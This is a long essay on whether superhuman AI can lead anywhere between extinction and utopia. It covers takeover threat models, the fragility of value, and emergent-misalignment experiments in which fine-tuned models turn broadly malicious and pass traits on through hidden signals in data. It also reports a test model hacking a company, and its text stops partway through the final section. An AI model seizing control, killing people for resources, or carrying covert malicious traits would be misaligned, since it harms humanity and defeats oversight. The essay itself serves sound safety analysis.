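# Extinction or Utopia: Does Superhuman AI Leave Room for Any Outcome in Between?

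## The claim that there are only two outcomes, and its premises

The two-outcome claim is that superintelligence, once built, will lead either to catastrophe or to the near-complete fulfilment of human wishes, with little chance of anything in between. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. The claim does not specify which outcome is more likely, so a person can hold it whether they think catastrophe is almost certain or very unlikely, as long as they consider anything in between very improbable.

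Some people say outright that there are only two outcomes. Turcotte (2026), in *Understanding the Promise & Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, says the options are "utopia or extermination" and calls a middle ground highly unlikely. Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the image-generation company Stability AI, said the outcomes are "just very binary" in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, titled *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. Other remarks are weaker evidence that the speaker holds this view. The quotation archive PolitiQuote, under *Elon Musk*, reports that Musk said in 2025 that the future was 80 or 90% likely to be "awesome" and about 10% likely to resemble *Terminator*. Musk may still think outcomes between those two are possible.

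MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the claim that there are only two outcomes, but they state it most carefully. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an "all-or-nothing" view that they think is common among people who expect superintelligence, and cites the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes for it. On this view, humanity either fails to give AI the right aims and permanently loses power, or succeeds and then uses AI to solve all its other problems. The bad outcome here is loss of power, while Turcotte's is death. Writers switch between the two, so the terms need to be defined first.

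### Terms

No one had built a superintelligence by September 2026, when the CBS News article *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported on the researchers who fear it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

An AI is aligned if its aims match what people would want on reflection, and misaligned otherwise. The definition refers to aims rather than behaviour because a system too weak to resist its operators may behave well whatever its aims. Obedience is not enough either, because the people an AI obeys may command things far from what everyone else would want. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by CBS News, warns that if companies did learn to control superintelligence, they would have made it obedient to "a tiny handful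 of people".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential catastrophe as extinction or anything else that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of intelligent life for desirable development. The magazine Skeptic quotes this definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Disempowerment means that humans survive but lose lasting influence over what happens. AI systems may gain control of the future against human wishes, which is called AI takeover, or people may give their influence away, which is the "handover" of society that Wang says nobody should accept. Lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power, whether good or bad, that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave.

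### From Good's "last invention" to the present

The fear that machines would take over came before the hope that they would bring utopia. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In a 1959 report, I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described how this could happen through an "explosion" in which machines design better machines. He wrote that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter.

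The version that people remember comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." It argues that an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. The machine could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book on the subject, points out that quotations usually drop this proviso, even though the conclusion depends on it.

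Good later switched from one extreme to the other. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

Bostrom added an account of why both outcomes might be permanent. In the retelling at Wait But Why (2015), species walk along a balance beam with extinction on one side and a kind of species immortality on the other. No species returns from extinction, and a civilisation that reached immortality would be safe from extinction forever. People who agree on little else now share this picture. In Shapira (2026), *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, the host and guest both expect godlike AI and argue only about how it ends.

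### The argument in five premises

Few of these writers set the reasoning out in full. It needs five premises.

1. AI passes quickly from human level to overwhelming superiority.
2. Whatever then holds power settles the future permanently.
3. AI with the wrong aims leaves humans nothing they value.
4. AI with the right aims delivers nearly everything people want.
5. Nearly right aims behave like wrong ones.

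The first two premises imply that the outcome is decided at a single moment. If machines surpass humans quickly, there is no long period in which the two are roughly matched and have to bargain. If the result is also permanent, nobody can later repair a mediocre start. The outcome then depends only on the aims of whatever is in charge at that moment.

The closeness of those aims to the right ones can be written as *a*, from 0 to 1, and the value of the outcome as *V(a)*, from 0 (nothing of value) to 1 (the best possible). Under premise 3, *V* is near 0 when *a* is low. Under premise 4, *V* is near 1 when *a* equals 1. These two premises alone would allow *V* to rise smoothly with *a*, passing through every middling outcome. Premise 5 rules this out by holding that *V* stays near 0 until *a* is almost 1 and then jumps. A middling outcome then requires *a* to land in the narrow range where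 the jump happens, which is improbable unless something steers it there, so the two-outcome claim follows.

The five premises don't specify how likely a superhuman AI is to have the right aims. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that present methods will produce the wrong ones. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) summarises the book as arguing that the goals developers specify in training will not remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a network they have grown rather than designed. Soares has also assigned probabilities to a range of outcomes. A reader could reject all of this, think alignment is easy, and still accept that only two outcomes are possible.

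### What opens when a premise fails

The argument needs all five premises, so each one that fails allows a different kind of intermediate outcome. Even if *V* is not smooth, an intermediate outcome is possible as long as something other than *a* affects the result.

If AI's capabilities rise slowly, societies will live for years or decades with AI that is powerful but beatable, and they will have accidents to learn from. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, argues in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE* that bad things can happen short of extinction, and that people then get a chance to stop. At least one such accident has already happened. CBS News reported that an AI model under test at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so serious failures can come before AI is overwhelmingly superior. But people may not act on them, and Shapira replied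 to Korman that he could not see who holds the stop button. The rise may also be uneven. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, an essay against the two-outcome picture, suggests that AI could be superhuman in mathematics and science without being superhuman elsewhere. In that case, the middle outcome is a world with remarkable machines where human institutions still make the decisions.

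Premise 1 depends on how fast progress would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year and that the efficiency with which developers can run it grows about tenfold. Together these would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year. If that rate held after AI research effort matched human effort, AI effort would be 25 times as large after one year and 625 times as large after two, while human effort grows by less than 5% a year. They expect a century of technological progress in under a decade, with slower gains where research depends on long or costly experiments. Turcotte speaks of centuries passing in weeks or days. The difference matters because a decade leaves room for many separate decisions, some of which will go well and others badly. This is roughly why MacAskill and Moorhouse can accept very rapid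 progress and still reject the all-or-nothing view.

Premise 2 fails if power stays divided or if later generations can undo what earlier ones did. Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he argues that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which somebody has to pay for every data center and the market keeps any one system from taking control of the future. The middle outcome would then be a lasting compromise in which no party gets all it wants. Narayanan's argument also requires humans to be among those parties, which competition among AIs does not by itself guarantee. Even if premise 2 holds, a permanent future can still fall in the middle if premise 3 or 4 fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to AI surveillance and automated armies, which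 could let an autocracy entrench itself indefinitely without any rebellion by the machines, an outcome that is neither extinction nor utopia.

The usual argument for premise 3 is competition for resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence spreading through the galaxies and turning stars into power plants for computation. Humans would be in the way, and it might kill them or let them die of neglect. Hinton's remark that there are "countless" ways AI could get rid of people "if it wanted to" concerns its ability, which premise 1 already grants, and leaves open whether it would choose to. Quillette (2024), which recounts Bostrom's reasoning, offers a milder possibility in which a curious AI keeps people on Earth as part of an "organism lab" and strip-mines the asteroids. The essay against a bimodal prediction adds that people may find it easier to trade with AIs than pessimists suppose.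 If either is right, misalignment ends in disempowerment with survivors, whose lives might be anything from wretched to very pleasant.

Premise 4 is perhaps the least argued for, although the evidence behind it is the most attractive. Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, foresees a fixed climate, a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks most people underestimate "just how radical the upside of AI could be". These claims are about what aligned AI could do, not whether anyone would use it that way. MacAskill and Moorhouse list problems that alignment would not solve. New weapons may arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and whoever controls the AI may seize power. People must also decide what rights to give digital beings and how to share out resources beyond Earth, and an agreement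 to share power may be possible only while nobody yet knows who will have it. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* argues that alignment may be fairly easy, but that humanity may never attempt anything as ambitious as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The result would be a decent world that falls far short of the best one.

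Without premise 5, outcomes between the two extremes become possible again. An AI whose aims were nine-tenths right might produce a future about nine-tenths as good, and ordinary, imperfect engineering would yield ordinary, imperfect results. This premise is the least visible of the five in popular statements of the claim, which tend to treat AI as either aligned or misaligned, with nothing in between. Turcotte writes, "If aligned, we win. If not, we lose." Without premise 5, this only defines what counts as winning and doesn't establish anything about the future.

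### Two readings of the claim

"Outcome" can mean what happens to the people alive when superintelligence arrives, or it can mean the value of the future, measured as the share of the best achievable long-run future that civilisation reaches. Turcotte uses the first sense when writing of living forever or dying. The essay against a bimodal prediction uses the second, and describes the standard story as a distribution with one peak near 0% of possible value and another near 100%. A later section defines this shape formally.

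The two readings can lead to opposite judgments of the same events. Suppose a misaligned AI leaves Earth to its inhabitants, keeps them healthy and comfortable, and takes everything else. The people living there would have good lives, better than almost anyone has now. But Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of more than a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. If the value of the future is proportional to the resources used to create it, humanity would have lost nearly all of that value. This would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even if nobody died.

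Much depends on that "if". Someone who values resources in strict proportion should be indifferent between a certain 80% of the universe and an 80% chance of all of it with a 20% chance of nothing, since both have an expected value of 0.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse, discussing how rival countries might share the gains from AI, think the certain share is much better. Most people would probably agree with them about their own lives, where a second fortune adds less than the first. If the same holds for civilisation as a whole, a comfortable Earth is worth far more than its share of the universe's resources, and the second reading starts to allow outcomes in between, which it doesn't if value keeps growing in proportion to resources.

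People can also disagree about whether the same future is the best outcome or the worst. Altman has called a "merge" with AI probably the best case for humanity, and its extreme form is people uploading their brains to computers. *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, published in Truthdig, calls this the extinction of the species. Narayanan gives a 5% chance that every human body will be discarded for silicon by 2050, but does not count it as doom. The judgment depends on what one thinks survives the change, and no forecast about technology will settle that.

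The strength of the premises also depends on the reading. A single inhabited planet spared by the AI is enough to refute premise 3 on the first reading, but it hardly weakens the premise on the second if value is proportional to resources. The reading also matters for premise 5, because an AI that wanted humans alive and content, but cared about nothing else they value, might look after living people quite well and still fill the galaxy with something worthless.

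## Nate Soares's probability table and the fragility of value

Much of the case against a middle outcome depends on premise 5, that an AI with nearly right aims would behave like one with wrong aims. In 2022 Nate Soares estimated the probabilities of a range of possible futures. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence. His colleague Rob Bensinger, who wrote up the exercise with him, sorted the futures into seven categories and asked how likely each would be in four scenarios. Soares answered off the cuff and called the numbers unstable, but thought them more informative than words like "unlikely".

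### Seven bins and four scenarios

The bins rank whole long-run futures by their value rather than by the fate of people now alive. "Reachable universe" below means everything civilisation could get to before meeting the limit set by cosmic expansion or the defended border of an alien civilisation.

| Bin | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | Civilisation realises at least 95% of the future's potential value |
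| Weak Utopia | It loses more than 5%, but does at least as well as a reachable universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as a reachable universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value with little or no conscious experience, such as a universe of tiny molecular squiggles |
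| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of the worst |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

In two of the scenarios, humans build superintelligence: in one it is aimed at what they would ideally want, and in the other it is misaligned. In the third, humans somehow never build it. In the fourth, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and uses its own superintelligence to run the reachable universe according to its values.

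If superintelligence is aligned, Soares puts almost all the probability on Strong Utopia. If it is misaligned, he gives Conscious Meh and Unconscious Meh odds of 1 : 9, and every other bin less than half a percent. If humans never build superintelligence, his odds are 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia, with almost nothing on Strong Dystopia. These odds sum to 33, so Pretty Good, for example, gets 7/33, or about 21%. He expects most of the aliens' futures to look "pretty good" or "meh" to a human, and fewer to look amazing or terrible.

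Soares's rows are conditional, so turning them into a forecast takes a probability of alignment. The last column below assumes 20%, purely for illustration.

| Bin | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI | Humans without superintelligence | 20% aligned, 80% misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | about 100% | about 0 | 3% | 20% |
| Weak Utopia | about 0 | about 0 | 15% | about 0 |
| Pretty Good | about 0 | about 0 | 21% | about 0 |
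| Conscious Meh | about 0 | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Unconscious Meh | about 0 | 90% | 42% | 72% |
| Weak Dystopia | about 0 | about 0 | 3% | about 0 |
| Strong Dystopia | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The column would still fit the two-outcome claim if the 20% were changed. At 90%, it would read 90, 1 and 9, with Weak Utopia and Pretty Good still empty.

The column for humans without superintelligence is very different, with about half of the probability (17/33) in Weak Utopia, Pretty Good and Conscious Meh. Even the 42% for Unconscious Meh comes largely from superintelligence, because Soares gives a 30% chance that these humans eventually lose the universe to a misaligned AI built by aliens. If that AI resembles the human-made kind, it accounts for 27 of the 42 percentage points (0.3 × 0.9).

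The gap in the middle appears with superintelligence, but superintelligence alone doesn't explain it, because Soares spreads the futures of superintelligent aliens across the middle bins. The difference is where the aims come from. Soares thinks that evolved species will often share some values with humans because similar pressures shaped them, whereas an AI trained to be good at tasks will share almost none. This counts against a strong version of premise 5. If aliens who only partly share human values can optimise a universe and leave it pretty good, then partly right aims sometimes bring partial value, and the middle is empty only because a misaligned AI's aims are so far from human values.

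The bins also vary greatly in width. Soares guesses that giving up superintelligence altogether would make the future orders of magnitude worse than one with aligned superintelligence. If so, a Pretty Good universe might hold less than 1% of the achievable value, and many futures that sound intermediate would be close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Is the aligned row true by definition?

One reader objected in the comments that asking how likely a good outcome is in the aligned scenario assumes the answer. The scenario stipulates that humans have solved all the problems of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, so it already includes a machine that creates good outcomes.

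Bensinger largely accepted this. He expected most people to agree about the aligned row and wanted that question included as a baseline, since any disagreement would probably come from different meanings of words like "ideally" and "good". He defended the misaligned row as a real prediction. He used "misaligned" to mean any case in which developers fail to make the AI do exactly what people want, and it permanently takes control and does something else. The result could be fairly close to what people wanted or wildly different, so the definition leaves open how bad it is.

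The reply is fair, but it means that only one of the two peaks is a finding about the world. It also leaves out a case that many people consider likely, in which an AI reliably does what its owners ask but nobody has worked out what humanity would ideally want. Soares's table has no row for such an AI, because it has not taken control, as an AI in the misaligned row would have, and it falls well short of the aligned row.

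Another reader disputed the misaligned row and proposed 10% Conscious Meh, 60% Unconscious Meh and 30% Weak Dystopia. Developers train today's models on targets such as predicting what humans write, which involve things people care about but aren't what people value. An AI that pursued a distorted version of those things could fill the universe with something worse than nothing. A reply in the comments argued that a conscious mind is complicated to build, and that most arrangements of matter related to predicting humans contain no experience. If the critic is right, though, getting closer to human values doesn't always help, and *V* can fall below 0 before it reaches 1.

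### "Value is Fragile"

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave the classic explanation of why an AI with aims fairly close to human ones could end up in a "Meh" bin. His essay *Value is Fragile* argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have inherited human morality reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no desire to avoid repetition would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He also describes a mind that knows exactly which feelings people enjoy but doesn't know that the feelings are supposed to be about something. It would feel as if it were making discoveries and helping friends when it was doing neither. Yudkowsky is less sure that a third kind of mind is possible, one that values real discoveries but not conscious experience, so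 that nobody would be there to enjoy them.

Even a superintelligence would have no reason to see repetition as a mistake if it did not feel boredom. It would explore for as long as exploring helped it find better options, then settle on the best one it had found. Yudkowsky argues that the human desire for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of evolution, and that most possible minds would lack it.

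Yudkowsky's essay is more careful than its reputation suggests. He writes, "Not every single blow will shatter all value", and claims only that more than one possible blow would. He does not fully defend this claim in the essay, saying that the argument depends on most of his earlier writing.

### Values that add and values that multiply

Whether a missing value is fatal depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things make a future good, and an AI delivers each at some level between 0 and 1. The worth of the future is the average of the ten levels if the values add, and their product if they multiply.

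| What the AI delivers | Values add | Values multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in full | 1 | 1 |
| Nine in full, the tenth at half | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Nine in full, the tenth not at all | 0.9 | 0 |
| All ten at nine-tenths | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The boredom example is persuasive because novelty seems to multiply the value of everything else in a future, so endless repetition would spoil the rest. Beautiful architecture seems more like something that adds value, since a future of happy, free and curious people in ugly buildings would still be very good. Yudkowsky's argument needs only a few values that multiply, as long as an AI is likely to miss one of them.

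The bottom two rows complicate premise 5. Both AIs are nine-tenths right on a simple count, but when values multiply, one scores zero and the other scores about a third of the maximum. With a hundred values instead of ten, the second AI would score about 0.00003 of the maximum. The measure *a* from the previous section is therefore too crude, because the kind of error matters as well as its size.

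Hard optimisation explains why the tenth value, novelty, would fall all the way to zero. A weak agent that doesn't care about novelty still lives in a world full of it, because it can't get rid of it or has no reason to. A superintelligence that controls all the resources does have a reason, because any resources that go to novelty could go to the nine things it cares about. It therefore pushes novelty towards zero, even without being hostile to it. This holds only if the AI can't completely satisfy those nine values with a small part of the universe, since it would then have no reason to eliminate the tenth.

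### When the correlation breaks

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples. The examples alone don't establish a general claim because, as Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, has pointed out, they are very particular ways of being slightly different from human values. Yudkowsky has sometimes made the broader claim that if one began to mutate an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would drop rapidly.

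The best argument that Carlsmith finds for this is called "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming at it, and the extremal version concerns what happens when someone pursues the measure extremely hard. For example, among the foods that early humans could find, sweeter ones generally had more calories, so a taste for sweetness served them well. That link fails across the much wider range of substances that chemists can make, where some of the sweetest, such as sucralose, supply almost no calories.

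The argument runs the same way for goals:

1. Let *U* be what people truly value and *W* a slightly wrong version of it.
2. Over familiar situations, *U* and *W* rise and fall together.
3. An extreme optimiser searches a vastly larger set of possible worlds for the one with the highest *W*.
4. Over that larger set *U* and *W* are no longer correlated, so the fact that a world has the highest *W* provides no information about its *U*.
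5. One should then expect the chosen world to be about as good as a world picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worthless.

The whole argument depends on step 4. Carlsmith says that the argument is not airtight and that its supporters need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. It can't break down for every small error. If *W* differs from *U* only by giving one value slightly too much weight, the best world by *W* will often be very good by *U* too. But the best world by *W* may be worth nothing by *U* if *W* leaves out a factor that multiplies the others. Nobody has shown which kind of error is typical of AI training, and this is the main weakness of premise 5.

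The usual picture of a misaligned AI also makes the conclusion look easier to reach than it is. Paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal, are not a slightly wrong version of human values. Carlsmith has suggested considering an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what those words mean. It is much less clear how much optimisation it would take before that AI and a properly helpful one aimed for radically different things.

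### The same argument between humans

The five steps don't mention AI, so they apply to any two agents with slightly different values. Carlsmith asks why they would not apply to two people. Some of his friends would be content to repeat the best experience forever or to live in an experience machine. If they would still feel that way on reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that they are, from his point of view, in effect paperclip maximisers.

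Moral theories illustrate the danger because they mostly agree on ordinary cases, such as that stealing from the poor is bad, but diverge when taken to extremes. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that utilitarianism taken to extremes ends with a universe of rats on heroin, and religious morality with people singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and often have similar friends. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty.

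Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI's values would drift as it reflected on them, because nothing corrects a choice of ultimate goals the way failed predictions correct false beliefs. Soares adds that the first AI minds will each be a messy mix of conflicting drives, and that their final aims will depend on how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith observes that all of this describes human minds as well. Taken to its conclusion, the reasoning implies that each person should trust nobody else with the future, and should distrust even the person they might become after reading a book or falling in love.

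Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. Carlsmith thinks many humans would create something far better than paperclips if they were given the universe. But anyone who agrees needs to explain why differences between human values would do less harm, and most explanations also apply to some AIs. One possibility is that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and if it is true, reflection might also lead an AI to the same values if it started close enough. Another possibility is that selfish wants are quickly satisfied, which would leave the rest of the universe to more generous motives. Developers could then try to build AIs whose wants can also be satisfied.

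The answer also affects the top row of Soares's table, since "what we'd ideally want" assumes there is a "we". A commenter defending the table predicted that one person's idealised values would give the same final answers as everyone's, partly because a reflective person would choose to take everybody else into account. If so, Strong Utopia is a coherent target. If not, whoever aims the superintelligence gets a utopia that may look like a "Meh" to everyone else, and one of the two peaks shrinks or disappears.

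### What the 2025 book adds

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

The argument starts from the difference between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind wants. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes. Many people want children, but *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, in the book's online supplement, notes that this is not the same as wanting genetic fitness. People also invented contraception and sucralose as soon as they could, which an observer of early humans could hardly have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training similarly makes an AI behave well in training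 but leaves open what it will prefer once it is powerful enough to have new options. They expect it to find substitutes for whatever its developers rewarded, as people did for sugar. They conclude that a superintelligence that gets its way will not create a world for flourishing people, because such people are not the most efficient way to satisfy most strange preferences.

The supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that alignment is not a single scale, so an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice. An AI with something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature might pursue its curiosity without consciousness and conserve an edited version of humanity that it found more agreeable, much as people who love nature might still remove parasites from it. On this account, caring about people in the right way is a narrow target.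 The next section considers whether an AI that misses the target might still spare some people.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the example of the mind without a taste for novelty, but they don't expect it to happen. They reason that engineers who could give an AI every human value except one would almost certainly be able to stop it before they finished. They also accept that nobody has to write out a complete list of human values, because an AI could in principle aim to do what people mean, which would point to all those values at once. But they think present methods are far too crude to instil that aim reliably.

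The book therefore depends less on premise 5 than the 2009 essay did. Its main claim is that AI's aims will be far from the right ones, so the outcome would be bad even if a near miss would not be. A reader who accepts this can explain the lower peak without a theory of fragility. But the empty middle then depends on facts about training, which better methods could change. If developers learned to get AI's aims mostly right, it would matter again whether a near miss is bad.

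The economist Robin Hanson objects that if unpredictable change destroys all value, it does so with or without AI. His review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), points out that human descendants will also change, through culture and selection, in ways nobody today can predict. Hanson also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training reveals nothing about later behaviour, and that all influence over AI has to come early. People might instead have a long time to reward some behaviour and discourage the rest.

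A reply posted under the review compares values to the design of an engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, and random changes to a blueprint will ruin one, but a competent engineer can still alter the design. Likewise, human descendants can preserve what matters because people who care about it will be choosing the changes. This answers part of Hanson's objection and shifts the dispute to whether AI training resembles engineering or random change. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, has argued that breeding animals is a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders observe their animals and select for the temperament they want, and AI developers do something similar. Breeding has produced friendly dogs, but breeders have never worked with animals smarter than themselves.

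### Do language models acquire values as a bundle?

Yudkowsky's thought experiment removes one value, boredom, and leaves the others intact. Whether real training could produce such a mind is partly an empirical question. If a language model learns each value separately, developers could easily miss one. If it learns them together, as parts of a character, developers are much less likely to leave out only boredom by accident.

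There is some reason to expect AIs to acquire human values as a bundle, since models learn from an enormous amount of human writing in which those values occur together. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that human concepts may become tangled up with an AI's drives, but argue that a jumble of such concepts would not give a superintelligence good motives.

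The most striking evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned a well-behaved model, training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The requests in the examples never asked for flawed code. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

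A control experiment presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone was not responsible. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly give users insecure code, and to have applied it generally.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for that character inside a model that no one had yet corrupted. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, process the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, any difference in internal activity had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields,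 including programming and sport, and found that the differences overlapped 657 times as much as chance would predict.

One round of fine-tuning on bad data normally left the model giving misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed this shared component from the model's activity throughout training, the figure fell to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared component to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields also did more damage than the fields' separate effects could explain, as one would expect if every field provides evidence about a single character.

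These results strongly support the idea of a bundle, but they have limits. Removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, and all the measurements come from one fairly small model. That model's answers also didn't show the original contrast between malicious and educational code. Versions trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with only 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small.

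Other work supports this. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models learn a broad change of character more easily than a narrow change of behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes evidence that models corrupted with different data end up with a similar internal representation of misalignment. The bundle of traits can even pass from one model to another through data with no apparent meaning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of the California penal code on murder). Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

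This counts both for and against premise 5. If values come as a bundle, a model that has acquired most of human decency has probably acquired the taste for novelty too, which makes the 2009 scenario much less convincing. But bundling also suggests another reason there might be no middle outcomes. In these experiments, a small error in the training data causes a large change in many kinds of behaviour. If the same is true of aims, training might tend to produce AIs with thoroughly good or thoroughly bad aims, and few in between.

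However, the measured rates don't look much like a switch, since Betley's corrupted model still gave acceptable answers to most questions. Corrupted models also go wrong in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. The paper introduces a benchmark that scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, and it treats the cause of the broad effect as unsettled. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the shared internal direction does not predict how misalignment changes when researchers alter the setup. Predictions based on where the training data lay in the original model's internal activity were more accurate. This looks more like ordinary generalisation from examples than a change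 of character.

Such experiments also may not closely resemble the way companies train AI. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports a criticism by Minder and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning only on narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for full training and recommend mixing in harmless examples. Yudkowsky and Soares would distrust even a perfect score, because they think good behaviour during training reveals little about what an AI will do once it can reshape the world, which none of the models in these experiments could do.

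## Would a misaligned superintelligence leave humans a share?

An AI could share no important human value and still leave people alive. Premise 3 is that AI with the wrong aims leaves humans nothing they value, which rules this out. The usual argument for the premise is that people and the AI would compete for resources. Soares and Christiano debated this question in 2023, and most later writing on it extends one side or the other.

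### What an indifferent AI would do

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI indifferent to humans would still have several reasons to kill them. Living things contain energy, and burning them would let the AI work slightly faster. The Sun contains far more energy, but surrounding it with collectors (a Dyson sphere) would leave Earth to freeze. The AI would also burn the biosphere if that yielded more energy than burning it used. Finally, people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than guarding against this forever.

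People often argue that a superintelligence might spare humans, just as humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that the number of horses fell dramatically once cars arrived, and that the rest are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them too. But he thinks that giving an AI even a slight concern for humans that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its aims is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

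Christiano replied in the comments that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, rather than 99%, and that Soares had done a poor job of explaining why the chance should be 50% rather than 1%. He wanted numbers, and guessed that an AI that killed everyone would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Even a tiny preference about whether humans live would outweigh that gain, he argued, so the question is whether the AI would have such a preference. Soares answered that he had meant only to show what a completely indifferent AI would do.

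### What sparing Earth would cost

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of 6.4 million metres at a distance *d* of 150 billion metres. The share of sunlight that hits it is π*R*² / (4π*d*²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A gap in the Dyson sphere that let Earth keep its light would therefore deprive the AI of one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

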